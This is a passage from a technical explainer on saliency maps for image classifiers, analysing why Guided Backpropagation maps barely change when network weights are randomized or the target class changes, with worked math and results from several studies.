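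Arun and colleagues also measured the similarity between the maps of two separately trained networks, a baseline that the 2018 experiments lacked. The Guided Backpropagation maps of two trained Inception v3 networks had an average SSIM below 0.5 on the pneumothorax images and above 0.5 on the pneumonia images. When the second network was a DenseNet-121, which has a different design, the average was below 0.5 on both. A drop in SSIM to around 0.5 under randomization may therefore be no larger than the difference between two working networks.

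Arun and colleagues tested whether maps from a trained network locate disease better than maps from a random one, by measuring how well each map's high scores coincided with the diseased areas marked on the X-rays. For pneumonia, Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network did no better than those from the random network (p = 0.6). For pneumothorax, the trained network's maps did better, but their performance did not differ significantly from that of a single map used for every patient, the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images. Guided GradCAM maps from the trained network did better than those from the random network on both diseases. GradCAM's own maps did too, so its coarse heatmap may account for much of Guided GradCAM's advantage.

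### The results by layer

The table puts these results in order of how far down the randomization went, along with the two earlier experiments.

| Random layers | Network | Guided Backpropagation map | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last dense layer | VGG-16 | Identical | Sixt and colleagues |
| All dense layers and top two convolutions | VGG-16 | Almost the same, by eye | Nie and colleagues |
| Upper layers only | Inception v3 | Unchanged | Erratum |
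| Upper and lower layers | Inception v3 | Distorted, but still resembles the image | Erratum |
| All | Inception v3, chest X-rays | Less similar than the maps of two different X-rays | Arun and colleagues |
| All | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Very different, by eye | Itazuri and colleagues |
| All | SSD | Different texture, with sharp outlines | Padmanabhan and colleagues |
| All | Faster R-CNN | Same texture, with a checkerboard | Padmanabhan and colleagues |

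No study with working code contradicts the finding for the upper layers, and every study of a classifier found that the maps changed once all the layers were random. There is less evidence about the cases in between. The four later groups either randomized layers from the output down or replaced the whole network, so whenever a lower layer was random, every layer above it was too. Only Nie and colleagues randomized a single lower layer and left the layers above it trained.

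The detectors' results differ at least partly because their architectures differ. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to act on, and the checkerboard pattern in Faster R-CNN's maps remains however the weights are changed.

The choice of measure matters more for the classifiers. "Distorted," "very different" and "still resembles the image" can all describe the same pair of maps, as with those from the trained and random networks of Nie and colleagues. A recent experiment with methods related to Guided Backpropagation shows that a map can change much more slowly than the computation that produced it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two networks' walks. The distance is 0 if the walks follow the same routes with the same probabilities and 1 if they share no route.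 For both the gradient and a common form of LRP, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer became random and then stayed near the level for a fully random network.

The maps changed less than the routes through the network. On VGG-16 with every layer random, the routes had changed almost completely, but the maps of one LRP variant still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals and a HOG similarity of 0.457. Adding up the routes pixel by pixel hid much of the change. Part of the remaining similarity probably comes from the input itself, since Sixt and colleagues point out that the basic LRP rule amounts to gradient times input in networks like VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its maps must resemble the photograph for another reason.

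## Why a network with random weights reproduces the image

A filter that responds positively to a patch of an image tends to resemble that patch, even if its weights are random. Nie and colleagues built their theory of Guided Backpropagation on this fact. Guided Backpropagation adds up copies of the active filters. With enough filters, the random parts cancel and the part that resembles the patch remains, so the map looks like the image even when the network is untrained.

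### A network small enough to calculate

Nie and colleagues began with a network that has a single convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a dense layer that outputs the class scores. They call it a three-layer network because they count the image as a layer.

Write the image as a list of numbers $x$. The convolutional layer has $N$ filters $w_1, \dots, w_N$ with $p$ weights each, and $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image that the filters cover. For example, if a filter spans three pixels of a one-dimensional image and moves one pixel at a time, the tenth patch consists of pixels 10, 11 and 12. The dense layer has a separate weight $V_{ij}^k$ for each filter $i$, patch $j$ and class $k$, so the class score is

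$$S_k(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij}^k \,\max(0,\; w_i^\top y_j).$$

All the weights, in the filters and in the dense layer, are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

For this network, the gradient map, the DeconvNet map and the Guided Backpropagation map all have the same form, which Nie and colleagues state as a lemma:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j} D_j^\top \sum_{i} h(V_{ij}^k)\,\tilde w_{ij}.$$

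The inner sum multiplies each filter by a number from the dense layer and adds the results, which gives a vector the length of a patch. $D_j^\top$ then places this vector in the image at the position of patch $j$. Where patches overlap, their values add up. $Z$ only scales the finished map.

Each method's rule for passing a signal back through the ReLU determines $\tilde w_{ij}$ and $h$. For the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, $\tilde w_{ij}$ is the filter $w_i$ if $w_i^\top y_j$ is positive and zero otherwise. For DeconvNet, it is always $w_i$. The gradient has $h(V) = V$, while Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet apply a ReLU in the backward pass, so they have $h(V) = \max(0, V)$. The lemma involves no approximation.

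### Why active filters point along the patch

In a two-pixel example, the patch is $y = (3, 4)$ and there are four filters. The filters (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2) each have a dot product of 5 with the patch, so they are active. Their opposites, (0.2, −1.4) and (−1.4, −0.2), each give −5 and are inactive. The two active filters sum to (1.2, 1.6), which is 0.4 times the patch, though neither filter looks much like the patch on its own. All four filters sum to zero.

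Gaussian weights make all four of these filters equally likely, because a filter with independent Gaussian weights has no preferred direction. For every active filter that leans to one side of the patch's direction, there is an equally likely one that leans to the other side. On average, the sideways parts cancel and only the part along the patch remains. That part is $t = w^\top y / \lVert y\rVert$, which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $c$. If only positive values count, its average is

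$$\int_0^\infty t\;\frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2c^2}\,dt = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w_{ij}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

For $y = (3, 4)$ and $c = 1$, the constant is about 0.40 and the patch's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the average is about (0.24, 0.32).

The proof in the conference version gives the constant as $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,c$, twice the correct value, because it leaves the inactive half of the filters, which contribute zero, out of the average. In a revised version, Nie and colleagues give $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and thank Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for finding an error. The correction doesn't change the map, because scaling by $Z$ removes the constant.

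### Why the map needs both ReLUs

Each filter is multiplied by its dense weight before it is added to the map. If the two active filters in the example have dense weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the gradient map adds half of the first and subtracts half of the second, which gives (−0.8, 0.6). This is at right angles to the patch, (3, 4). Guided Backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight and returns (−0.1, 0.7), which resembles the patch only weakly but does point partly toward it. Every filter that Guided Backpropagation keeps points partly toward the patch, so the resemblance builds up over many filters. It doesn't build up this way in the gradient map, which is as likely to subtract a filter as to add it.

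The dense weights are independent of the filters, so the average of each product is the product of the averages:

| Method | Average of $h(V)$ | Average of $\tilde w$ | Map of a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, y/\lVert y\rVert$ | Noise |
| DeconvNet | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | 0 | Noise |
| Guided Backpropagation | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, y/\lVert y\rVert$ | Each patch's direction |

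Nie and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the image, $s_k(x) \approx x$, for any class $k$. They show in Theorem 2 that the gradient and DeconvNet maps are approximately Gaussian noise. Noise is correct for the gradient, because the scores of a random network depend on the pixels in a random way. The recognizable picture in the Guided Backpropagation map comes from deleting the negative values.

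### A locally normalized image

The average filter points in the same direction as the patch, but its length doesn't depend on the patch's brightness. The patches (3, 4) and (30, 40) both give (0.24, 0.32), although the second is ten times as bright. This happens because Guided Backpropagation uses only the sign of each filter's response, which determines whether the unit was active, and brightening the whole patch doesn't change the sign.

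Signal processing has a version of the same limit. *Sharp Guarantees for Solving Random Equations with One-Bit Information* (2019) deals with recovering an unknown vector from the signs of its inner products with random Gaussian vectors. These signs don't depend on the unknown vector's magnitude, so even the best method can at most estimate its direction.

A backward pass that weighted each filter by its own response $\max(0, w^\top y)$ would preserve the relative sizes of the patches. The average would be $\tfrac{c^2}{2}\,y$, so with $c = 1$ the patches (3, 4) and (30, 40) would come back as (1.5, 2) and (15, 20). Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, had studied a pass of this kind. They started from values in a hidden layer, ran the layer in reverse to make an input, and proved that if the weights are random, the forward layer recovers nearly the same hidden values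 from that input. Their argument also depends on cancellation. The terms that carry the signal contain squared weights, so they are never negative and add up, while the remaining terms average to zero.

To get from the patches' directions to $s_k(x) \approx x$, Nie and colleagues need one more assumption. After the patches are pasted back, the value of the map at pixel $t$ is, apart from a constant,

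$$x_t \sum_{j\,:\,t \in \text{patch } j} \frac{1}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

If all patches had the same length $C_0$ and we ignored the image's borders, every pixel would have the same factor, so the map would be a scaled copy of the image. The proof assumes equal patch lengths, qualifying this with the word "ideally." Real photographs don't satisfy this assumption because shadow patches have much smaller values than sky patches.

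The difference is easy to see in a row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 and patches two pixels wide. The formula gives these values for the four pixels in the middle:

| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Map | 1.41 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.41 |

The dark half and the bright half appear equally bright in the map, and only the boundary between them stands out. A random network's map is therefore closer to a locally normalized image, in which each neighborhood has about the same brightness. Such an image keeps contours and texture, including faint texture in dark regions, but loses most of the difference in brightness between regions.

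Nie and colleagues also write that increasing the number of filters can lead to "a perfect recovery of the input." This holds only if the patches have equal lengths. More filters remove the noise around the average, but the average is still the normalized patch. They don't compare their maps with a normalized copy of the photograph, so they don't test this consequence of their formula.

### How many filters it takes

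With few filters, the sideways parts don't cancel completely and the patch is hard to make out. For the number of filters that brings the average of $\tilde w_{ij}$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ of its expected value, Nie and colleagues give a bound of about

$$N \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out some smaller factors. The important quantity is $p$, the number of weights in a filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,700 filters. Nie and colleagues describe this as on the order of a thousand and conclude that ordinary convolutional networks can recover the image because their filters are small.

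The bound comes from *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017), in which Lugosi and Mendelson studied how well one can estimate an average from a limited sample. Their main result is for a special estimator that copes with frequent extreme values, whereas a saliency map is a plain sum. But they note that similar bounds hold for the plain average when extreme values are rare, as they are for Gaussian filters.

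The bound is a rough guide at best. With $c = 1$, the expected value has a length of 0.40, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of that length. The bound also leaves out the dense weights $h(V)$, which add noise. According to a variance calculation, the map needs about three times as many filters to reach the same relative accuracy when these weights are included.

Real networks have far fewer filters than this. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, for which the formula gives an error of 0.65, more than the length of the average. Yet the maps from a random VGG-16 are clear, probably in part because the patches overlap. When 3-by-3 filters move one pixel at a time, each pixel lies in nine patches, and the map adds up nine estimates of it. The bound doesn't account for this overlap because it applies to a single patch.

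### The experiments with small random networks

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on their photograph of a tabby cat, which was 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels. They drew the weights from the same distribution as in their partly trained VGG-16. Their convolutional network had 256 filters, each 7 by 7 by 3, with a stride of two pixels. For comparison, they built a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each of which received the whole image.

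Only Guided Backpropagation on the convolutional network produced a recognizable cat. The gradient and DeconvNet gave noise on both networks, as Theorem 2 predicts, and Guided Backpropagation gave noise on the fully connected one.

The theory also explains this last failure. One can treat a fully connected network as a convolutional network with a single patch, the whole image, so $p$ is 150,528 instead of 147. The weights of active units still correlate positively with the image, but 4,096 units are far too few to average out the noise.

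Next, they varied the number of filters and hidden units. For the fully connected network, they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the computation manageable.

| Network | Weights per filter or unit | Filters or units | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 147 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | Improves with the number of filters |
| Fully connected | 12,288 | 5,000, 10,000, 40,000, 70,000 | Improves with the number of units, but 70,000 units do worse than 64 filters |

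In both rows, more filters or units give a better picture, as the theory predicts. Nie and colleagues take the comparison between the rows as confirmation that small filters matter, but the bound alone predicts the opposite order, with a smaller error for the fully connected network. That network has 5.7 units for each weight in a unit (70,000 / 12,288), while the convolutional network has only 0.44 filters for each weight in a filter (64 / 147).

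Overlap narrows the gap here too. The filters are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so a typical pixel falls in about 12 patches. Counting each patch as a separate estimate raises the convolutional network's ratio to about 5.3, nearly the same as the other network's. The convolutional network's picture also has 12 times as many pixels, which may make the cat easier to recognize through the remaining noise. Its advantage thus comes from small filters that scan the image in overlapping steps, and perhaps from the larger picture, but the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

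Nie and colleagues judged all of these maps by eye, which is good enough to tell a cat from pure noise but less reliable for ranking two noisy pictures of different sizes.

### Max pooling and DeconvNet

DeconvNet produces noise in the small network, but its maps of real networks show recognizable objects because of max pooling. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already observed that, apart from the classifier's output, DeconvNet seems to use information from the forward pass only through its switches, the positions of the maxima recorded during pooling.

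Nie and colleagues explained this observation with their formula. In a network with max pooling after the ReLU, the backward pass sends each value from the layer above only to the position that had the largest response in its pooling window. Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so if any unit in the window was active, the largest response belongs to an active unit. Pooling therefore selects mostly active filters, as the forward ReLU does in Guided Backpropagation. The average of $\tilde w$ is then no longer zero, and the patch's direction reappears.

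The substitute isn't exact. If no unit in the window was active, pooling still picks one, and DeconvNet adds a filter that points away from the patch. In a 2-by-2 window, this would happen one time in 16 if the signs of the four responses were independent. It probably happens more often, because neighboring patches overlap and tend to produce similar responses. Pooling also drops every active unit except the one with the largest response. Using more filters doesn't remove either problem, and Nie and colleagues suggest that these problems might cause the odd texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

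Adding a max-pooling layer to the random three-layer network changed DeconvNet's map from noise to a recognizable cat. The gradient map remained noise, and the Guided Backpropagation map still showed the cat. This is the most convincing of the small experiments because the theory predicts which of the three maps should change, and the two versions of the network differ only in the max-pooling layer.

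### From one convolutional layer to many

In a deep network, the last step of the backward pass has the same form as in the lemma, except that the value $R_{ij}$ arriving at each first-layer unit comes from a long chain of layers instead of a single dense weight $V_{ij}$. If the $R_{ij}$ behave like the $V_{ij}$, that is, like independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, then everything derived for the small network also holds for the deep one.

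Nie and colleagues argue that they do behave this way if all the weights in the network are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. Their proof works on the sum that produces $R_{ij}$, which has one term for each unit in the second layer:

$$R_{q} \approx \sum_{t} \Gamma_{qt}\; b_t\; \max(0, R'_t).$$

Let $q$ be a first-layer unit, $\Gamma_{qt}$ the weight between it and second-layer unit $t$, and $R'_t$ the value that arrived at unit $t$ from above; $b_t$ is 1 if unit $t$ was active and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that the layers are wide, so that no single weight has much influence on whether a unit is active. $\Gamma_{qt}$ is therefore approximately independent of $b_t$, and likewise of $R'_t$. With many second-layer units, the sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and its mean is zero because the mean of $\Gamma_{qt}$ is zero. The last step of the proof is to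 conclude that the values for different first-layer units are independent because they are uncorrelated.

Two of these steps are doubtful. The proof assumes that the entries of a layer's weight matrix are independent. But a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, so the same few weights recur throughout the matrix and most other entries are zero.

The other weak point is the assumed independence of $\Gamma_{qt}$ and $b_t$. If a second-layer unit was active, its weights lean toward the input it received, for the same reason that an active filter leans toward its patch. The effect is tiny for any single weight, but the sum adds up many of them with multipliers that are never negative. The image builds up this way in the small network, so it is inconsistent to neglect the same effect one layer higher. $R_{ij}$ is probably larger on average for first-layer units that responded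 strongly. This should improve the recovery, because the filters of those units resemble their patches more closely, and it would restore some of the brightness that the small network loses.

The experiments with deep networks support the conclusion in any case. In Nie and colleagues' VGG-16 with fully random weights, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation both reconstructed the fine detail of the cat, while the gradient map was noise. Photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff gave consistent results.

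A ResNet-50 with random weights produced broadly similar pictures, but with a grid-like texture on top. Nie and colleagues suspect that skip connections cause the texture, but leave the question open. Their theory doesn't include skip connections, yet ResNet-50 still recovers the image, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the theory's exact assumptions.

Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem about methods that modify the backward pass, but the proof requires each layer to multiply by a matrix without negative entries. Guided Backpropagation doesn't meet this condition. Sixt and colleagues say it fails differently, cite Nie and colleagues' analysis for the theory, and report that their own results agree with it.

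### Random networks and trained networks

The theorem explains why a completely random Inception v3 still gives a map that looks like the input, the observation that Adebayo and colleagues fell back on in their erratum. It also implies that two networks with different random weights should give nearly the same map of a photograph, since any large set of Gaussian filters has the same average. Among random networks, then, the map does not depend on the particular weights.

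A randomization test compares a random network with a trained one, and the theorem doesn't imply that their maps are equal. The theorem depends on the filters pointing in all directions equally often. If every filter were instead a positive or negative multiple of (−1, 1), the patch (3, 4) would come back as a multiple of (−1, 1), which shows that the second pixel is brighter but not how bright either pixel is. The uniform patch (4, 4) would activate no filter and leave a blank in the map. Trained filters do have preferred directions, and the trained VGG-16 dropped parts of the cat photograph that the random one kept.

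Nie and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is in principle unrelated to a network's decisions. The theorem about random weights cannot establish this for a trained network. A random network has no learned decisions, so even a perfect method would produce a map that showed none. Their conclusion therefore depends on a separate argument about what the upper layers of a trained network contribute to the map.

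## Why the upper layers and the chosen class barely alter the map

The choice of class, such as "cat" or "dog", only determines which of the last layer's weights the backward pass starts with. Randomizing the last layer replaces those starting weights with random ones. In both cases, the forward pass through the layers below stays the same. A method whose maps don't change when the last layer is randomized should therefore also give nearly the same map for every class.

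### Maps of one image for different classes

Two years before the randomization tests, Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that the choice of unit barely changes the map. One of the methods they tested, DeSaliNet, has the same rule at the ReLU as Guided Backpropagation. They ran a photograph forward through AlexNet, an early classifier with eight layers of weights, and recorded the active ReLUs and the pooling switches. They ran the backward pass from three starting points: the most active unit, another unit picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The three maps hardly differed, especially when the pass started from the deepest layers. They concluded that the recorded ReLUs and switches determine the map far more than the chosen unit does.

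They also used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The network had learned only 215 of the 445 object categories in these photographs. With DeSaliNet's maps of AlexNet, they labeled 82.3% of the pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 79.0% when they used a fixed blob instead of a map. The gain is modest, but it suggests that such maps can pick out an object even when the network has no class for it.

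Nie and colleagues measured how much the chosen class changes the map on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they picked two classes at random and computed the L2 distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that a map shows evidence for the class; two pictures of pure noise are also far apart. The small distance for Guided Backpropagation is more informative because it shows that changing the class barely changes the map. In the trained network, DeconvNet's distance was slightly larger than Guided Backpropagation's, which agrees with the finding that online workers identified the explained object more often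 from DeconvNet maps.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 images. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that fail their randomization test, including Guided Backpropagation, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so they are not ideal for this test. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, used PASCAL VOC 2007, whose everyday photographs often contain several kinds of object. They measured the correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, following Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) in *There and Back Again*. They computed it on the HOG features of the maps, so it reflects the directions of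 edges.

They also ran a "pointing game" on photographs with several kinds of object. A method scores a hit if the brightest pixel in its map for a class lies on an object of that class. In a restricted version, they made only the map for the highest-scoring class and used it for every object in the picture. If the score stays the same, making a separate map for each class doesn't put the brightest pixel on the right object any more often.

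| VGG-16 | Correlation between the two classes' maps | Pointing game, % | Restricted game, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| GradCAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |

Guided Backpropagation and the gradient differ only in the backward ReLU, so this step accounts for the difference between 0.99 and 0.44. Khakzar and colleagues found the same pattern in two related methods. RectGrad passes a value down only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. When they also let large negative products through, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.72. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.59 when they restored negative contributions to a form of LRP that passes down only positive ones.

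Researchers disagree about how much the plain gradient's maps change with the class. Nie and colleagues report a large change, while Mahendran and Vedaldi found hardly any. Results from the pointing game may help reconcile these findings. Using the right class raises the gradient's score by 7.6 points, compared with 25.2 for GradCAM and 1.2 for Guided Backpropagation. Two gradient maps can differ at almost every pixel, giving a large pixel distance, and still look alike because they highlight the same region. Some overlap is also legitimate, because a dog's ears may raise the score for "dog" and lower the score for "cat."

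Nie and colleagues also changed the prediction by altering a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the network's error. VGG-16 then classified the panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. This is a single example, and a noisy gradient map might change after any small disturbance, even if the prediction stayed the same. But the Guided Backpropagation map for "busby" clearly doesn't show what caused the new prediction.

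How much this matters depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where small local features predict the disease and the scan contains no evidence for a competing class. A map of those features might be useful even if it were the same for every class. But in a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map that is the same for every class cannot show which animal led to which label.

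### The first dense layer of a trained network

The theorem that Guided Backpropagation recovers the image applies only to networks with random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give a separate argument in two parts, one about the convolutional layers and one about the dense layers.

Most of the trained filters in the first layer respond to edges, and a patch that activates none of them is blank in the map. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a "dead zone." Each further convolutional layer removes more patches, so the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph can appear in the map.

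The dense layers then combine what is left. VGG-16's first dense layer has 4,096 units. Let $g_m(x)$ be the Guided Backpropagation map of unit $m$ in this layer, and let $V_m^k$ be the value that arrives at the unit when the pass starts from class $k$. Nie and colleagues write the map for the class as

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{m} \max(0, V_m^k)\; g_m(x).$$

They argue that $g_m(x)$ is nearly the same picture, $F(x)$, for every unit. The sum is then a positive multiple of $F(x)$, and the scaling factor $Z_k$ removes the multiple. For example, if three units receive 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for "cat" and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for "dog," the sums are $0.8\,F(x)$ and $0.5\,F(x)$, and the two maps are identical after scaling. Random values from the upper layers would give the same result, as long as some were positive.

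This explanation depends on the claim that the units share one picture. As evidence, Nie and colleagues picked two of the 4,096 units at random and plotted histograms of their weights. Both looked like narrow bell curves of about the same shape. But a histogram shows only how often each value occurs, not which input has which weight. For example, the weight lists (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but opposite effects.

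Similar weight histograms also aren't enough to make all the units' pictures alike. The weights are the same whichever method makes the map, so if similar histograms were enough, gradient maps would also be the same for every class, apart from their sign and scale. The 0.44 correlation shows that they aren't. If the units do share a picture under Guided Backpropagation, the backward ReLU must be responsible.

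The formula also adds up finished maps, whereas Guided Backpropagation adds the units' signals first and then sets negative values to zero in the layers below. The order can change the result. If one unit sends (1, −1) down and another sends (−1, 1), zeroing the negatives before adding gives (1, 1), but adding first gives (0, 0). The formula is therefore an approximation even if the units' pictures are alike.

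Nie and colleagues' conclusion has better support than this step of the argument. Their map barely changed when all the dense layers were random, and the class-swap tests also support the conclusion.

### How deleting negative values makes two signals alike

Suppose the backward passes for "cat" and "dog" reach the same three active units with the values (2, 1, −2) and (2, −2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The backward ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The two signals no longer have opposite signs at any unit, so each unit either increases their dot product or adds nothing to it.

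The average effect is easy to calculate for wide layers with independent Gaussian weights. If two signals have a cosine similarity of $\rho$ when they arrive at a layer's ReLUs, then after the deletion it is

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Multiplying by the next layer's random weights leaves this similarity roughly unchanged, and the next ReLU increases it again. Two classes with unrelated weights in the last layer start with a similarity of 0. VGG-16 has two ReLU layers among its dense layers and 13 among its convolutional layers.

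| ReLU layers passed on the way down | Guided Backpropagation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 (end of the dense layers) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 15 (the image) | 0.92 | 0 |

For both classes, the gradient keeps positive and negative values and passes through the same units that were active in the forward pass, so the signals for the two classes stay unrelated down to the input.

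The calculation also suggests why a layer's position matters. If only the dense layers are random, their backward signals still pass through 13 ReLU layers that make them more alike, while a signal leaving the second convolutional layer passes through only one. Randomizing a low layer also changes the forward pass from that layer upward. Both effects make the map more sensitive to the lower layers, as in Nie and colleagues' experiments with partly trained networks.

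Trained weights are neither Gaussian nor independent, so 0.92 is only a rough guide. But it shows that the backward ReLU alone can remove most of the difference between two classes, even when the weights have no special structure.

### The theorem about non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues proved a stricter result for a different group of methods. These methods use the $z^+$ rule, which divides the relevance of each unit among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. If $h_j$ is the output of lower unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to upper unit $i$, the share that unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ is

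$$\frac{\max(0,\,w_{ij}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\,w_{ik}h_k)}.$$

No share is negative, so each layer of the backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. The whole pass is a product of such matrices. The theorem states that a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$. Such a matrix turns every starting signal $v$ into

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c,$$

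which is a multiple of the same list $c$. The upper layers can then change only the map's overall scale.

Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows in the region where no coordinate is negative, and they span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each column with a non-negative mixture of the old ones, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each further matrix until all the columns point almost the same way.

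For a small example, suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

and the pass starts from (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog."

| Layers | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.88 |
| 4 | (0.531, 0.469) | (0.469, 0.531) | 0.99 |
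| 8 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.99997 |

Matrices with negative entries don't have to behave this way. A matrix with the columns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) rotates both signals by the same angle, so they stay at right angles however many layers there are.

The theorem requires that the sizes of the matrices stay within a bound and that the sequence of matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Because the theorem describes an infinite product, Sixt and colleagues simulated how fast the columns converge in a finite one. They built chains of random matrices that resembled the layers of VGG-16, with half the entries set to zero and none negative. After seven multiplications, the columns agreed to within the computer's rounding error. In a real VGG-16, they used a $z^+$ method to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the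 same photograph. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between the maps summed to 0.000371.

None of this proves anything about Guided Backpropagation. Its backward ReLU makes the signal non-negative, but the next step multiplies the signal by the layer's ordinary weights, which can be positive or negative. The columns can therefore point in any direction, so there is no shrinking cone. The backward pass also isn't a product of fixed matrices, because which values it sets to zero depends on the signal. Sixt and colleagues call the result "a different failure."

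Their cosine measurement does apply to Guided Backpropagation, however. They replaced the signal at an upper layer with two lists of random Gaussian numbers, ran the backward pass from each and recorded the cosine similarity of the two signals at every layer below. They used 200 images with five random lists each. Every method with a modified backward pass reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, an LRP setting that weights negative contributions heavily. Guided Backpropagation's signals therefore become even more similar than the random-weight calculation predicts. A similarity near 1 indicates a matrix close to rank 1 for a $z^+$ method, but for Guided Backpropagation it shows only that two quite different signals from above end up almost the same.

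In convolutional layers, the team computed this similarity separately at each position of the feature maps, so it doesn't measure whether a signal is stronger on the left of the image than on the right. Upper layers could therefore brighten or dim whole regions while the similarity stayed at 1. For Guided Backpropagation, the pointing game results suggest that they rarely do, since the brightest pixel is about as likely to fall on the correct object when the map is computed for the wrong class as when it is computed for the right class.

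DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it keeps negative evidence and combines it with positive evidence. It carries a positive and a negative signal down through the network. At each linear layer, it computes the new positive signal by combining the positive signal from above times the positive weights with the negative signal from above times the negative weights. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that each signal passed only through weights of its own sign. The altered DeepLIFT then converged like the other methods, as the theorem predicts. Because the test changed only one part of one method, it is strong evidence that the interaction of positive and negative values preserves information from the upper layers. Guided Backpropagation deletes the negative values before they can interact with the positive ones.

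### Class information in Guided GradCAM

GradCAM also uses a ReLU, but only once, after summing the weighted feature maps. Feature maps that count against the class can therefore cancel those that count for it. Khakzar and colleagues tested how much this cancellation matters by taking absolute values before the sum. The correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69, and the advantage of using the right class in the pointing game shrank from 25.2 points to 2.3.

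Guided GradCAM multiplies this class-specific heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map that is almost the same for every class. If we write $G$ for that shared map, the products for two classes are approximately

$$\mathrm{upsample}(L^{\text{cat}})\odot G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{upsample}(L^{\text{dog}})\odot G.$$

Wherever $G$ is not zero, the two products differ only by the ratio of the heatmaps. On VGG-16, each of the heatmap's 14 by 14 cells covers a square 16 pixels wide. Everything that distinguishes "cat" from "dog" in the finished picture comes from these 196 numbers, because interpolation smooths the steps between cells but adds no information.

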